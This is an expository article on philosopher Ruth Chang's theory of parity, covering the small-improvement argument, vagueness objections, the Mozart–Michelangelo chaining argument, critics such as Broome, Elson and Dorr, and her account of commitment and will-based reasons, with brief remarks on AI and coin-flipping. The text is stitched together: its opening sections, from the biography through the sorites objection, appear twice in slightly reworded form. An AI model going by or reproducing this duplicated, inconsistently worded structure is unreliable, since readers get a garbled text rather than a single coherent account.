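# Ruth Chang on hard choices, parity and AI alignment

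## Who Ruth Chang is and what she means by parity

Ruth Chang is an American philosopher who holds the Chair of Jurisprudence at the University of Oxford. She writes about value, reasons and choice, and is the main proponent of the view that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation parity and describes such things as "on a par". Most philosophers and economists have assumed that comparing values works like comparing lengths, where one thing must be more than, less than or equal to another. If Chang is right, this assumption fails for many familiar choices, such as those between careers, places to live and people to marry. She thinks people can rationally settle such choices by committing themselves to an option, and that designers of artificial intelligence build the mistaken assumption into their systems.

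Chang studied at Dartmouth College and took a law degree at Harvard before she turned to philosophy at Oxford. In her doctoral thesis there, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argued that valuable things are never incomparable and can compare in more ways than people commonly suppose. Her mentor was the Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who had been working on an idea related to parity. She recalls in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that he did not laugh when she brought him the idea of parity as a graduate student. In 1997 she also edited *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*, a collection with essays on the question by John Broome, Joseph Raz, Donald Regan and others, several of whom are her opponents below. She taught for many years at Rutgers University in New Jersey and returned to Oxford in 2019, to the chair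 that H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin once held.

### Comparing without a common unit

On Chang's account, every comparison is a comparison in some respect. Mozart might be better than Michelangelo in creativity and worse in some other respect, but he is not simply better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls whatever matters in a given comparison the covering consideration. It can combine several qualities. "Goodness as a career", for example, may just be a list that includes salary, interest of the work and time for family life. The list must stay the same throughout an argument, because changing it partway would let one prove almost anything.

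The assumption she attacks is trichotomy: if two things are comparable, then one is better, or it is worse, or the two are equally good. People often run the denial of trichotomy together with a different idea, that some values have no common measure. Two things are incommensurable, in Chang's usage, when no single scale of units measures both of them in the relevant respect. The word goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that the diagonal of a square and its side share no unit of length. (Some of the authors below use "incommensurable" more loosely, for any two things that trichotomy fails to fit.)

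Two things can be comparable even if there is no unit for measuring them. We can still rank them and judge roughly how far apart they are. For example, achieving a lifetime's goal is much better than eating a gourmet meal, even though there are no units of well-being, or "flourishons" as Chang calls them, by which it is 6.4 times as good.

Incomparability is a stronger notion. Two things are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation tells us how two things stand to each other ("better than", "a whole lot worse than"), while a negative one tells us only how they do not ("not worse than"). Many writers instead define incomparability as the failure of the three standard relations, which would make parity impossible by definition. Chang responds with a story about people on one side of a river who recognise only "better" and "worse". A visitor from the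 other side tells one of them that their two fish are equally good, and he replies that if neither fish is better, they cannot be compared. We can take the two men to be merely using a word differently, but we can also take the first man to have overlooked something. If the second reading is possible, our ordinary idea of comparability does not come with a fixed list of relations. Someone who recognises only the three standard relations might then have overlooked something too, though the story does not show that anyone has.

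### The small-improvement argument

To show that the three relations sometimes all fail, Chang borrows an argument which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974 and which Raz and others later used to establish incomparability. Imagine a particular career as a corporate lawyer and a particular career as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems the better career. Then:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
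2. The legal career with $1,000 more in salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with $1,000 more is not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the original two careers are not equally good. If they were, anything better than the one would be better than the other, and the extra $1,000 would have settled the matter.

It follows that law is not better than philosophy here, nor worse, nor equally good. The logic is not in much doubt, but opponents dispute whether anyone is entitled to the judgements in the first and third steps.

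Regan, for one, would attribute hard comparisons to ignorance. When we struggle to compare two very different careers, perhaps one is better, or they are exactly equal, and we cannot tell. Chang begins her answer with cases where this is hard to believe. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so there seems to be no hidden fact here. A sceptic may grant this and insist that careers are different. In response, Chang imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two candidates have written, taken advice from around the world, argued at length, and concluded that neither shows more philosophical talent. She thinks the members have positive evidence that neither is better,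 not just a lack of evidence that one is, and that a critic who says they are wrong needs to explain why careful people so regularly make this mistake.

She also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular verdict. In it, the salary of one career rises a dollar at a time, from a point where that career is clearly worse than some very different career to a point where it is clearly better. It seems that one dollar cannot take it from worse to better, so at some salary in between it is neither. If the two careers were equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so one dollar would make the difference after all. A determined believer in trichotomy will reject the premise that one dollar cannot make that difference, because if there is a point of exact equality, a one-dollar raise can cross it.

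In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested whether people other than philosophers judge in this way, using participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one study, 99 people compared successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist, while 97 others compared jobs at two law firms. They could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse than the second. The experimenters then added two extra holidays to one option and asked again. Of the 42 people who had called law and art neither better nor worse, 33 (78.6 per cent) gave the same answer again. Only 9 people (9.8 per cent) did so with the two law firms, and nearly everyone else chose the job with the extra holidays. Another study, about leisure, used an evening with friends against sport as the hard case and two fitness clubs as the easy one. In the hard case 60 per cent kept their answer,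 while in the easy case 77.4 per cent switched to the improved club.

Participants also answered a third question, whether the improved option was better than its own original. Chang's argument needs them to say yes. In the career study 20 of the 33 did, which does not differ significantly from chance. In the leisure study 70.8 per cent did, which was significant. The complete pattern therefore appeared in about a fifth of those who compared law with art. That is enough for Chang, who needs only some cases, but it is weaker support than the confident tone of the philosophical literature suggests. The results also don't rule out ignorance as the explanation. Participants could not answer "I can't tell", and someone too uncertain about the original comparison for two days' holiday to settle it would have given the same replies.

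### Vagueness

Another explanation is that the judgements are more or less right, but only because the word "better" is vague. Most predicates have borderline cases. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and law and philosophy may likewise be a borderline case of "better career". Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

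Broome gave the idea its best-known defence in the 1997 volume. He compares a series of better and better legal careers with one philosophical career. The worst legal careers are worse than the philosophical one, the best are better, and in a zone between them neither seems better. Since "better" is vague, the upper edge of that zone should be blurred. For some legal careers near it, it should be false that philosophy is better, but neither true nor false that law is better. Broome holds that this is impossible, because if it is false that philosophy is better and not false that law is better, then law is better. So a firm zone in which neither is better cannot have blurred edges. Since there must be vagueness somewhere, he concludes that the whole zone is vague. Elson, who also defends a vagueness view, rejects Broome's argument for it in *Heaps and Chains* (2014).

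Chang responds by arguing that hard cases do not behave like borderline ones, rather than by rebutting Broome's argument directly. Suppose Jack must put Herbert, a borderline case, on either the "bald" or the "not bald" pile, and the result has no consequences. He may as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert on the other pile, they have no real disagreement, since each has made an arbitrary decision about a word. Now suppose they must decide whether Mozart was "more creative than" Michelangelo. Tossing a coin seems inappropriate here, and if Jack and Jill differ, they have something to argue about. The contrast is even clearer with "morally better than", where it would be odd to decide the question by stipulating a new sense for the words.

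It is unclear how much this proves. Evaluative words may be vague in a more contentious way than "bald" is, so that people keep arguing about their borderline cases. Chang allows that such vagueness may exist, but replies that its defenders must explain what it is, since under existing theories of vagueness, we can resolve borderline cases arbitrarily. That demand is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof without settling the dispute. The intuition about coins is also weaker than she supposes, because many people say a random procedure is acceptable even for a hard choice.

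### From Mozart to Michelangelo

Someone can agree that none of the three relations holds, and that vagueness doesn't explain why, yet still conclude with Raz that the two careers are incomparable. Chang's chaining argument, which runs as follows, is meant to rule out that conclusion.

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative. (Assume that this is a case where the small-improvement argument works.)
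2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. So Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable.
3. A series of imaginary sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing from his neighbour by a small change in one respect of creativity.
4. Between two things of very different kinds, a change as small as that cannot produce incomparability where there was comparability before.
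5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor next to Talentlessi, and with the one after that, and in the end with Michelangelo.

Since none of the standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they must be comparable in a fourth way.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She does not claim that it holds everywhere. Suppose one state of society counts as better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in another, the states are incomparable. But if the 9 in the second state rises to 10, that state becomes better than the first. This small change makes the states comparable because the result depends on a rule about who gains and who loses, without weighing one person's gain against the other's loss. Chang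 says the principle applies only where we can trade the relevant respects off against one another. The third step, which uses a series of small changes, can also run into a problem. Raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600 by small steps may at some point introduce a new value, membership of the upper class, so that the careers no longer differ in only one respect. She thinks that her example of the sculptors avoids this problem, and her argument needs only one series that does.

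Elson objects that the principle may be plausible only because it hides a vague boundary. He compares Chang's argument to a sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap, which might reason that a person with £1 is not rich, that one more pound cannot make a person rich who was not rich before, and that a person with a million pounds is therefore not rich. This reasoning is appealing because "rich" has a vague boundary, and Elson suspects that "comparable with Mozart" has one too. Chang had anticipated the charge and relied chiefly on her case that hard comparisons are not borderline ones. Elson points out that this does not answer an opponent who agrees with her about that. Such an opponent can say that Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, that Talentlessi is definitely comparable with him, and that only the boundary between comparable and incomparable is vague. That vagueness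 would also explain why the principle seems so obvious. If the boundary is sharp, then some small change does cross it, and Chang's principle merely contradicts the view she set out to refute. I think Elson shows that nobody who started out believing in incomparability has to give it up because of Talentlessi, though he does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the argument is definitely a sorites.

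## Who Ruth Chang is and what she means by parity

Ruth Chang is an American philosopher who holds the Chair of Jurisprudence at the University of Oxford. She writes about value, reasons and choice, and is the main proponent of the view that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation parity, and describes two such things as "on a par". Most philosophers and economists have assumed that comparing values works like comparing lengths, where one thing must be more than, less than or equal to another. If Chang is right, this assumption fails for many familiar choices, such as those between careers, places to live and people to marry. She thinks people can rationally settle such choices by committing themselves to an option, and she also thinks the designers of artificial intelligence build the mistaken assumption into their systems.

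Chang studied at Dartmouth College and took a law degree at Harvard before turning to philosophy at Oxford. Her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), argued that valuable things are never incomparable and that they can compare in more ways than people commonly suppose. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she recalls that her mentor, the Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit, did not laugh when she, as a graduate student, brought him the idea of parity. He had a related idea of his own. In 1997 she also edited *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*, a collection of essays on incomparability by John Broome, Joseph Raz, Donald Regan and others. She taught for many years at Rutgers University and returned to Oxford in 2019, to the chair once held by H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin.

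### Comparing without a common unit

On Chang's account, every comparison is made in some respect. Mozart might be better than Michelangelo in creativity and worse in another respect, but he cannot simply be better. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) calls the respect that matters in a given comparison the covering consideration. It can include several qualities. "Goodness as a career", for example, may just be a list of things such as salary, interest of the work and time for family life. The list must stay the same throughout an argument, because otherwise one could prove almost anything by changing it partway through.

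The assumption she attacks is trichotomy: if two things are comparable, then one is better, or it is worse, or the two are equally good. People often run the denial of trichotomy together with a different idea, that some values have no common measure. Two things are incommensurable, in Chang's usage, when no single scale of units measures both of them in the relevant respect. The word goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that the diagonal of a square and its side share no unit of length. (Some other authors use "incommensurable" more loosely, for any two things that trichotomy fails to fit.)

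Two things can be comparable even if there is no unit for measuring them both. We can still rank them and judge roughly how far apart they are. For example, achieving a lifetime's goal is much better than eating a gourmet meal, although there are no units of well-being, or "flourishons" as Chang puts it, in which it is 6.4 times as good.

Incomparability is a stronger notion. Two things are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation says how two things do relate ("better than", "a whole lot worse than"), while a negative one says only how they do not ("not worse than"). Many writers define incomparability as the failure of the three standard relations, which makes parity impossible by definition. Chang responds with a story about fishing. The people on one side of a river recognise only "better" and "worse". A visitor from the other side tells one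 of them that their two fish are equally good. This baffles him, because he thinks that if neither fish is better, they cannot be compared. We can take the two to be using a word differently, or we can take the first man to have overlooked something. If he has overlooked something, our ordinary idea of comparability does not come with a fixed list of relations, and someone who recognises only the three standard ones might have overlooked something too, though the story does not show that anyone has.

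### The small-improvement argument

To show that the three relations sometimes all fail, Chang borrows an argument which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974 and which Raz and others later used to establish incomparability. Imagine a particular career as a corporate lawyer and a particular career as a philosopher, and fill in the details so that neither seems the better career. Then:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
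2. The legal career with $1,000 more in salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with $1,000 more is not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the original two careers are not equally good. If they were, anything better than the one would be better than the other, and the extra $1,000 would have settled the matter.

It follows that law is neither better than philosophy, worse than it, nor equally good in this case. The logic is not in much doubt, but opponents dispute whether anyone is justified in being so confident that neither career is better.

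Regan, for one, would attribute the judgement to ignorance. Very different careers are hard to compare, so perhaps one is better, or they are exactly equal, and we cannot tell. Chang first answers with cases where this is hard to believe. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You don't seem to be missing any hidden fact, because you are the authority on what tastes better to you. For a sceptic who grants this but insists that careers are different, Chang imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two candidates have written, taken advice from around the world, argued at length, and concluded that neither shows more philosophical talent. She thinks the members have positive evidence that neither is better, not just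 a lack of evidence that one is, and a critic who says they are wrong must explain why careful people so regularly make this mistake.

She also has a version of the argument that depends on no particular verdict. In it, the salary of one career rises a dollar at a time, from a point where that career is clearly worse than some very different career to a point where it is clearly better. It seems that one dollar cannot take it from worse to better, so at some salary in between it is neither. If the two careers were equal at that salary, fifty cents less would make the first worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so one dollar would take it from worse to better, which contradicts the premise. A determined believer in trichotomy will reject that premise, because if there is a point of exact equality, a dollar can take the career from just below it to just above it.

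In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested whether people other than philosophers judge in this way, using participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one study, 99 people compared successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist, while 97 others compared jobs at two law firms. They could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse than the second. The experimenters then added two extra holidays to one option and asked again. Of the 42 people who had called law and art neither better nor worse, 33 (78.6 per cent) gave the same answer again. Only 9 people (9.8 per cent) did so with the two law firms, and most of the others chose the job with the extra holidays. A study about leisure found a similar contrast, using a choice between going out with friends and doing sports as the hard case and a choice between two fitness clubs as the easy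 one. In the hard case 60 per cent kept their answer, while in the easy case 77.4 per cent came to favour one club.

A third question asked whether the improved option was better than its own original, which the argument also needs. In the career study, 20 of the 33 said yes, which is not significantly different from chance. The complete pattern therefore appeared in about a fifth of those who compared law with art. In the leisure study, 70.8 per cent said yes, a significant majority. A fifth is enough for Chang, who needs only some cases, but it is less than the confident tone of the philosophical literature would lead one to expect. The results also do not rule out ignorance as an explanation. Participants could not answer "I can't tell", and a person whose uncertainty was larger than the value of two days' holiday would have given the same replies.

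### Vagueness

Another explanation is that "better", like most predicates, has borderline cases. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and law and philosophy may similarly be a borderline case of "better career". Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

Broome gave the idea its best-known defence in the 1997 volume. He compares a series of legal careers, each better than the last, with one philosophical career. The legal careers at the bottom are worse than the philosophical one, those at the top are better, and in between is a stretch where neither seems better. Since "better" is vague, the upper edge of that stretch should be vague too. There should be legal careers for which it is false that philosophy is better, but neither true nor false that law is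 better. Broome holds that this combination is impossible, because if the first claim is false and the second is not, law is better. So a zone where it is definitely true that neither is better cannot have vague edges. Since the vagueness must be somewhere, he concludes that it fills the whole stretch. Elson also defends a vagueness view, but in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) he rejects Broome's argument for it.

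Chang responds to Broome by arguing that hard cases differ from borderline ones, not by dissecting his argument. Suppose Jack must put Herbert, a borderline case, on either the "bald" or the "not bald" pile, and the result has no consequences. Jack may as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert on the other pile, they have no real disagreement, since each has made an arbitrary decision about a word. Now suppose they must decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. Tossing a coin seems inappropriate, and if Jack and Jill differ, they have something to argue about. The contrast is even sharper with "morally better than", because it would be odd to settle a moral comparison by stipulating a new meaning for the words.

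It is uncertain how much this proves. Evaluative words may be vague in a more contentious way than "bald" is, so that people keep arguing about their borderline cases. Chang allows that such vagueness may exist, but replies that its defenders must explain what it is, since existing theories let us resolve borderline cases arbitrarily. The demand is fair, but it only shifts the burden of proof. The intuition about coins is also weaker than she supposes, because many people find a random procedure acceptable even for a hard choice.

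### From Mozart to Michelangelo

Someone can agree that none of the three relations holds between the two careers, and that vagueness doesn't explain this, and still conclude, as Raz does, that the careers are incomparable. Chang tries to block that conclusion with her chaining argument.

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative. (Assume that the small-improvement argument works here.)
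2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. So Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable.
3. A series of imaginary sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing from his neighbour by a small change in one respect of creativity.
4. Between two things of very different kinds, a change as small as that cannot produce incomparability where there was comparability before.
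5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor next to Talentlessi, and with the one after that, and in the end with Michelangelo.

Since none of the standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they must be comparable in a fourth way.

The argument depends on the claim about small changes, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She does not think it holds everywhere. Suppose one state of society counts as better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in another, the states are incomparable. Raise the 9 in the second state to 10, and it becomes better than the first. Here a small change does turn incomparability into comparability, because the rule forbids weighing one person's gain against the other's loss. Chang says the principle applies only where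 we can trade off the relevant respects against one another. A series of small changes may also bring in a new value. If we gradually raise a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600, we may at some point add membership of the upper class, and then the careers no longer differ in only one respect. She thinks the series of sculptors avoids this problem, and her argument needs only one series that does.

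Elson attacks the principle directly, suggesting that Chang's argument may be a sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. In one sorites, a person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound cannot make someone rich who was not rich before, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. This reasoning is appealing because "rich" has a vague boundary, and Elson suspects that "comparable with Mozart" has one too. Chang had anticipated the charge and relied chiefly on her case that hard comparisons are not borderline ones. Elson points out that an opponent can agree with her about that and still say that Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, that Talentlessi is definitely comparable with him, and that only the boundary between the two regions is vague. That vagueness would also explain why the principle seems so obvious. If the boundary is sharp, then some small change does cross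 it, and Chang's principle merely contradicts the view she set out to refute. Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the argument is definitely a sorites, but someone who already believes in incomparability does not have to give it up because of Talentlessi.

Chang also has an argument for parity that does not need the chain. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) starts from the observation that people choose careers and homes as rational agents. When two things are equally good, there is a rational verdict on how they compare, and we may pick either. When they are incomparable, there is no verdict, and we can only plump for one, like Sartre's young man, who must join the Free French or stay with his mother in a world that holds no reasons for either. Choosing a career does not seem to be like that. Raz disagrees. He thinks that even if a pear and a banana are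 incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to take it. Chang answers that if the want already counted when we compared the fruit, Raz counts it twice, and if it did not, he changes what the choice is about by bringing it in. This seems a better argument than the chain, though an incomparabilist can still deny that rational choice requires a verdict and say it is enough that the chosen option is not worse.

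Messerli and Reuter also tried to test for incomparability. They asked 71 people who had said law was neither better nor worse than architecture how many extra holidays would lead them to choose one of the two. If the careers were strictly incomparable, they reasoned, only the appeal of the holidays could decide the choice, so people who care more about holidays should ask for fewer. They found no significant correlation (r = −0.07). This is weak support for comparability, because it is a null result from a single pair of careers, and one might expect people who love holidays to ask for fewer of them under parity too.

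### What parity is

So far parity is only what remains when the other explanations have gone. Chang's positive account, in *Hard Choices*, starts from the difference in value between two things. Such a difference can favour one side or neither, and it can have some size or none. Four combinations matter:

| Relation | Does the difference favour one side? | Is its size more than zero? |
|---|---|---|
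| A is better than B | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse than B | Yes, B | Yes |
| A and B are equally good | No | No |
| A and B are on a par | No | Yes |

The last row looks odd, because if two things differ in length, one must be longer. Chang thinks values are different because they have qualities as well as quantities. Lemon sorbet is tart and refreshing, while apple pie is sweet and comforting. A thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure overall than a generous slice of pie, but a decent bowl of sorbet is in the same neighbourhood as a regular slice. Each is better in some ways and neither is better overall, yet the difference between them is more than zero, unlike the difference between two identical bowls of sorbet. Chang proposes that two things are on a par if they differ greatly in quality but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. She admits that these conditions are imprecise.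 Two essays may both deserve a B, one original but badly developed and the other solid but dull, and one may still be better, in which case we drew the neighbourhood too roughly.

Parity also differs from equality in that it is not transitive. If one thing is as good as a second, and the second is as good as a third, then the first is as good as the third. This does not hold for parity. Apple pie with whipped cream is on a par with lemon sorbet, and lemon sorbet is on a par with plain apple pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie, not on a par with it. "Better than" remains transitive. However, parity invalidates the familiar rule of thumb that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and not worse in any other, because "not worse" may now mean "on a par".

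Some philosophers accept most of this but doubt that it calls for a new basic relation. Joshua Gert proposed in 2004 that "better" means roughly "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake". On this view, two things are on a par if choosing either would not be a mistake, and this may stay true even if one is slightly improved. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replies that if Gert can define all the relations by mistakes in choice, parity is no worse off than the others, just as defining every colour by its wavelength does not abolish red. She adds that his definition fits incomparable things equally well, since choosing either of them would not be a mistake.

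Gert also represents the value of a thing by a range of numbers instead of a single one, and counts one thing as better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. This rule allows for pairs in which neither is better, but it allows too many. If the legal career has the range from 3 to 5, and the same career with $1,000 more has the range from 3.1 to 5.1, the ranges overlap, so the rule does not count the better-paid version as better. Chang uses a mathematical proof in *Parity, interval value, and choice* to conclude that representing values by ranges is incompatible with parity.

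Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis is more favorable to Chang's view. On his account, one thing is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Chang calls this the most detailed model with room for parity, but she does not rest her case on it because it presupposes that value is a matter of which attitudes are fitting. It also has a technical consequence that Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) find unacceptable in *The case for comparability*. Suppose the only permissible attitudes are preferring A to B and being indifferent between them. Then A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A, yet A is not better than B, because nobody is required to prefer it.

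### Whether everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues have a much larger target than Rabinowicz. They argue that trichotomy is part of the logic of comparative words, as is the principle that if the soup is better than the salad, and the salad better than the dessert, then the soup is better than the dessert. Their thesis covers every adjective. If two things are each at least as good as themselves, then one of them is at least as good as the other, and the same holds for "tall" or "creative". The condition that each thing be at least as good as itself excludes cases where the adjective doesn't apply, such as "hairy" applied to songs. In their terminology, Chang believes in incomparability, because she holds that neither of two things on a par is at least as good as the other. They deny that any such pairs exist, so their disagreement with her is not only about terminology.

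Part of their case rests on a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better than the second. This seemingly harmless principle creates a problem for parity. Suppose a legal career and a slightly improved version of it are both on a par with the same philosophical career, and only the improved version is good enough to count as a good career. If the philosophical career is good, it is better than the original legal career. If it is not good, the improved legal career is better than it. Either way, one of the legal careers is not on a par with the philosophical career after all. Chang might reply that things in the same neighbourhood should fall on the same side of any line between good and not good. But a series of small improvements from a poor career to a good one has to cross that line somewhere, so a defender of parity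 must either explain why nothing is on a par with both the career just before the line and the one just after it, or give up Strong Monotonicity.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) answers the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. Chang regards the question of which relations exhaust comparability as substantive. Dorr and colleagues agree that a dispute about logic can be substantive, so neither side can win by definition. Two questions remain open. The first is whether the judgements in the small-improvement argument are true as they stand, which Dorr and colleagues and the vagueness theorists deny. The second is whether, if those judgements are true, law and philosophy are on a par or merely incomparable. The chaining argument does not persuade Raz's side on the second question, and Chang's case there depends on whether rational choice needs a comparison.

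## Commitment: how people settle hard choices

Someone who concludes that two careers are on a par still has to choose one. Philosophers usually describe a rational person as one who recognises existing reasons and responds to them, and on that description she has no further basis for choosing. Chang thinks such a person can also create a new reason by committing herself to one of the careers.

### Law or philosophy

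In an example from *Hard Choices*, a person we can call Clare can become a lawyer, which offers financial security, or a philosopher, which offers intellectual excitement. She has studied both careers and taken advice, and she finds them on a par. The security and the excitement are "given" reasons because they count in favour of the careers regardless of what she wills.

Clare may now commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, putting herself behind it as people do with a spouse or a political cause. On Chang's view, this commitment gives her a will-based reason for philosophy. Together with her given reasons, it can make philosophy the career she has most reason to choose. Another person with the same given reasons might commit to the security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither would be mistaken.

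Clare may instead drift. She might go to law school because it is the safe choice or would please her parents, without standing behind either consideration. Chang regards drifting as rational too, since Clare's given reasons do not count against law, but drifting adds nothing to the reasons she already had.

Whether Clare commits or drifts affects her later choices. Suppose she commits to philosophy, and a law firm then offers her a slightly better job than the one she turned down. By her given reasons alone, that job would still be on a par with philosophy, and she would have to make the hard choice again. But while her commitment lasts, she can have most reason to refuse. If she instead drifted into law and later gets another chance at a philosophical career, she faces the original hard choice again, apart from whatever a few years of legal practice have changed.

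Chang points out in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009) that even an arbitrary choice can affect later ones. Suppose Clare has chosen law, and someone offers her a slightly worse philosophical career than the one she passed up. If she swaps, she ends up with a worse career than she could have had at the start, so arguably she should refuse. But this reason comes from the order of the offers, and she would have it even if she had chosen law by flipping a coin.

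Chang presented her view to a general audience in a 2014 TED talk, "How to Make Hard Choices", which had reached 10 million views according to the podcast interview *Ruth Chang* (Yeoh, 2024). She argued that because people assume trichotomy, they think every hard choice has a best answer that they are too ignorant to see. She said they then tend to take the safest option, as she did when she went into law. She urged her audience to treat hard choices as opportunities to decide who to be, and described people who let the world decide for them instead as drifters.

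In the interview with Yeoh, Chang is kinder to drifters. She says that most of the people who write to her about a hard choice cannot commit, and she advises them to try one option in a small way and see how it goes. She learned at law school that she could not stand behind being a lawyer. She was supposed to spot a dozen legal issues in each scenario, but she would pick one, think about it philosophically and miss the rest.

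### Given and will-based reasons

The technical view begins from a puzzle about deliberation. Clare may be as certain as she needs to be that her reasons favour neither career, yet it seems appropriate for her to keep deliberating. If she has finished weighing her reasons, what is she deliberating about? Chang answers in the 2009 paper that deliberation has two stages. Clare first finds and weighs her given reasons, and then considers which facts to make into reasons by an act of will.

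This depends on a distinction between what a reason is and what makes it one. In *Grounding practical normativity* (2013), Chang treats the question of what makes something a reason as metaphysical, and separates it from the normative question of when people have reasons. A given reason gets its force from something other than the will, perhaps from facts about value or from desires. A will-based reason, which her earlier papers call "voluntarist", gets its force from the will. A single fact can supply both kinds of reason, much as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on the same object. So the excitement of philosophy can give Clare a second, will-based reason without double counting.

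She could even commit to a fact that had no bearing on the choice before, such as a cousin's whim that she become a philosopher. But the fact must be one that could count in favour of the option. The fact that you are wearing red shoes, for example, cannot normally be a reason to give somebody a kidney. Clare also cannot create will-based reasons for anyone else, and nobody else can create them for her, so correctly predicting her commitment would not create the reasons that the commitment itself would.

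Chang calls the whole position hybrid voluntarism, and it gives priority to given reasons. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Chang argues that people can create will-based reasons only when their given reasons have run out, and that a will-based reason can never reverse a verdict based on given reasons. Her papers differ over what "run out" covers. In *Hard Choices* it means that the given reasons are on a par. The 2013 paper also includes cases where they favour one option, but by no definite amount. For example, a cancer researcher who is close to a vaccine might be dating a man who needs a kidney. Her given reasons favour keeping her kidney, because the operation would endanger her work. She can still create a reason to donate it, which weakens the case for keeping it but does not overturn it.

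The wider condition has an unattractive consequence, which Chang accepts. If a woman has committed to a husband who beats her, she has less reason to leave him than she would otherwise have, though she still has most reason to leave. Many people would say the commitment gives her no reason to stay. The narrower condition in *Hard Choices* avoids this result, because her given reasons to stay and to leave are far from being on a par.

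### Promises, intentions and commitments

Chang distinguishes commitments from promises, though in ordinary speech a commitment is often a promise. A promise needs another person to accept it, whereas Clare can commit to philosophy alone in her room. Chang illustrates the difference with romantic films in which a carefree bachelor must resolve on his own that the heroine is the one; otherwise his wedding vows would be empty. She also thinks that promises and commitments produce reasons in different ways. If you promise to meet someone for lunch, you have a reason to go because of a principle that already applied to you, that people have a reason to do what they promise. When you commit, your own will makes a fact a reason.

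Intentions are closer to commitments, but Chang agrees with Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, that intending to do something does not create a reason to do it. If you intend to cut off your thumb at noon, following through may be consistent, but you have no more reason to do it than before. Bratman also describes "self-governing policies", which are intentions to treat certain considerations as reasons. Clare might adopt a policy of treating intellectual excitement as a reason. Chang thinks such policies come closest to commitments but still do not create reasons. If the excitement already gives Clare a reason, her policy did not create it, and if it does not, she is only pretending that it does.

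Chang compares committing to stipulating what a word means. If you decide that "glig" will mean "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", then it does, at least for you. In the same way, Clare wills the excitement of philosophy to be a reason for her. She need not do so consciously, and she can undo it at any time. The effects of a commitment can outlast it, though, because people usually act on their commitments and others come to rely on what they do. A husband who withdraws his commitment may still owe alimony, because his earlier actions left him with given reasons that he cannot will away.

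### The coin test

In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter on artificial intelligence, Chang uses coin flips to distinguish hard choices from others that resemble them. She calls flipping a coin intrinsically permissible when it is permissible because of how the options relate to each other, and not because it would save time or make the chooser popular. She says it is intrinsically permissible under uncertainty, since we are in effect choosing between two black boxes. It is also intrinsically permissible when options are incomparable and we can only plump for one, or when a vague word leaves the answer indeterminate, as with Herbert's baldness. In a hard choice, it never is.

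The claim about uncertainty is too broad. A patient who thinks one of two drugs is probably safer is still uncertain, but she should not toss a coin. Judging by the black boxes, Chang seems to mean cases where the evidence favours neither option.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) challenges the claim that hard choices should not be settled at random. Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. Even if the small-improvement argument works for these two holidays, picking one at random still seems entirely appropriate. Wang agrees with Chang that flipping a coin often seems wrong for a choice like that of Sartre's student, but thinks many hard choices are less weighty.

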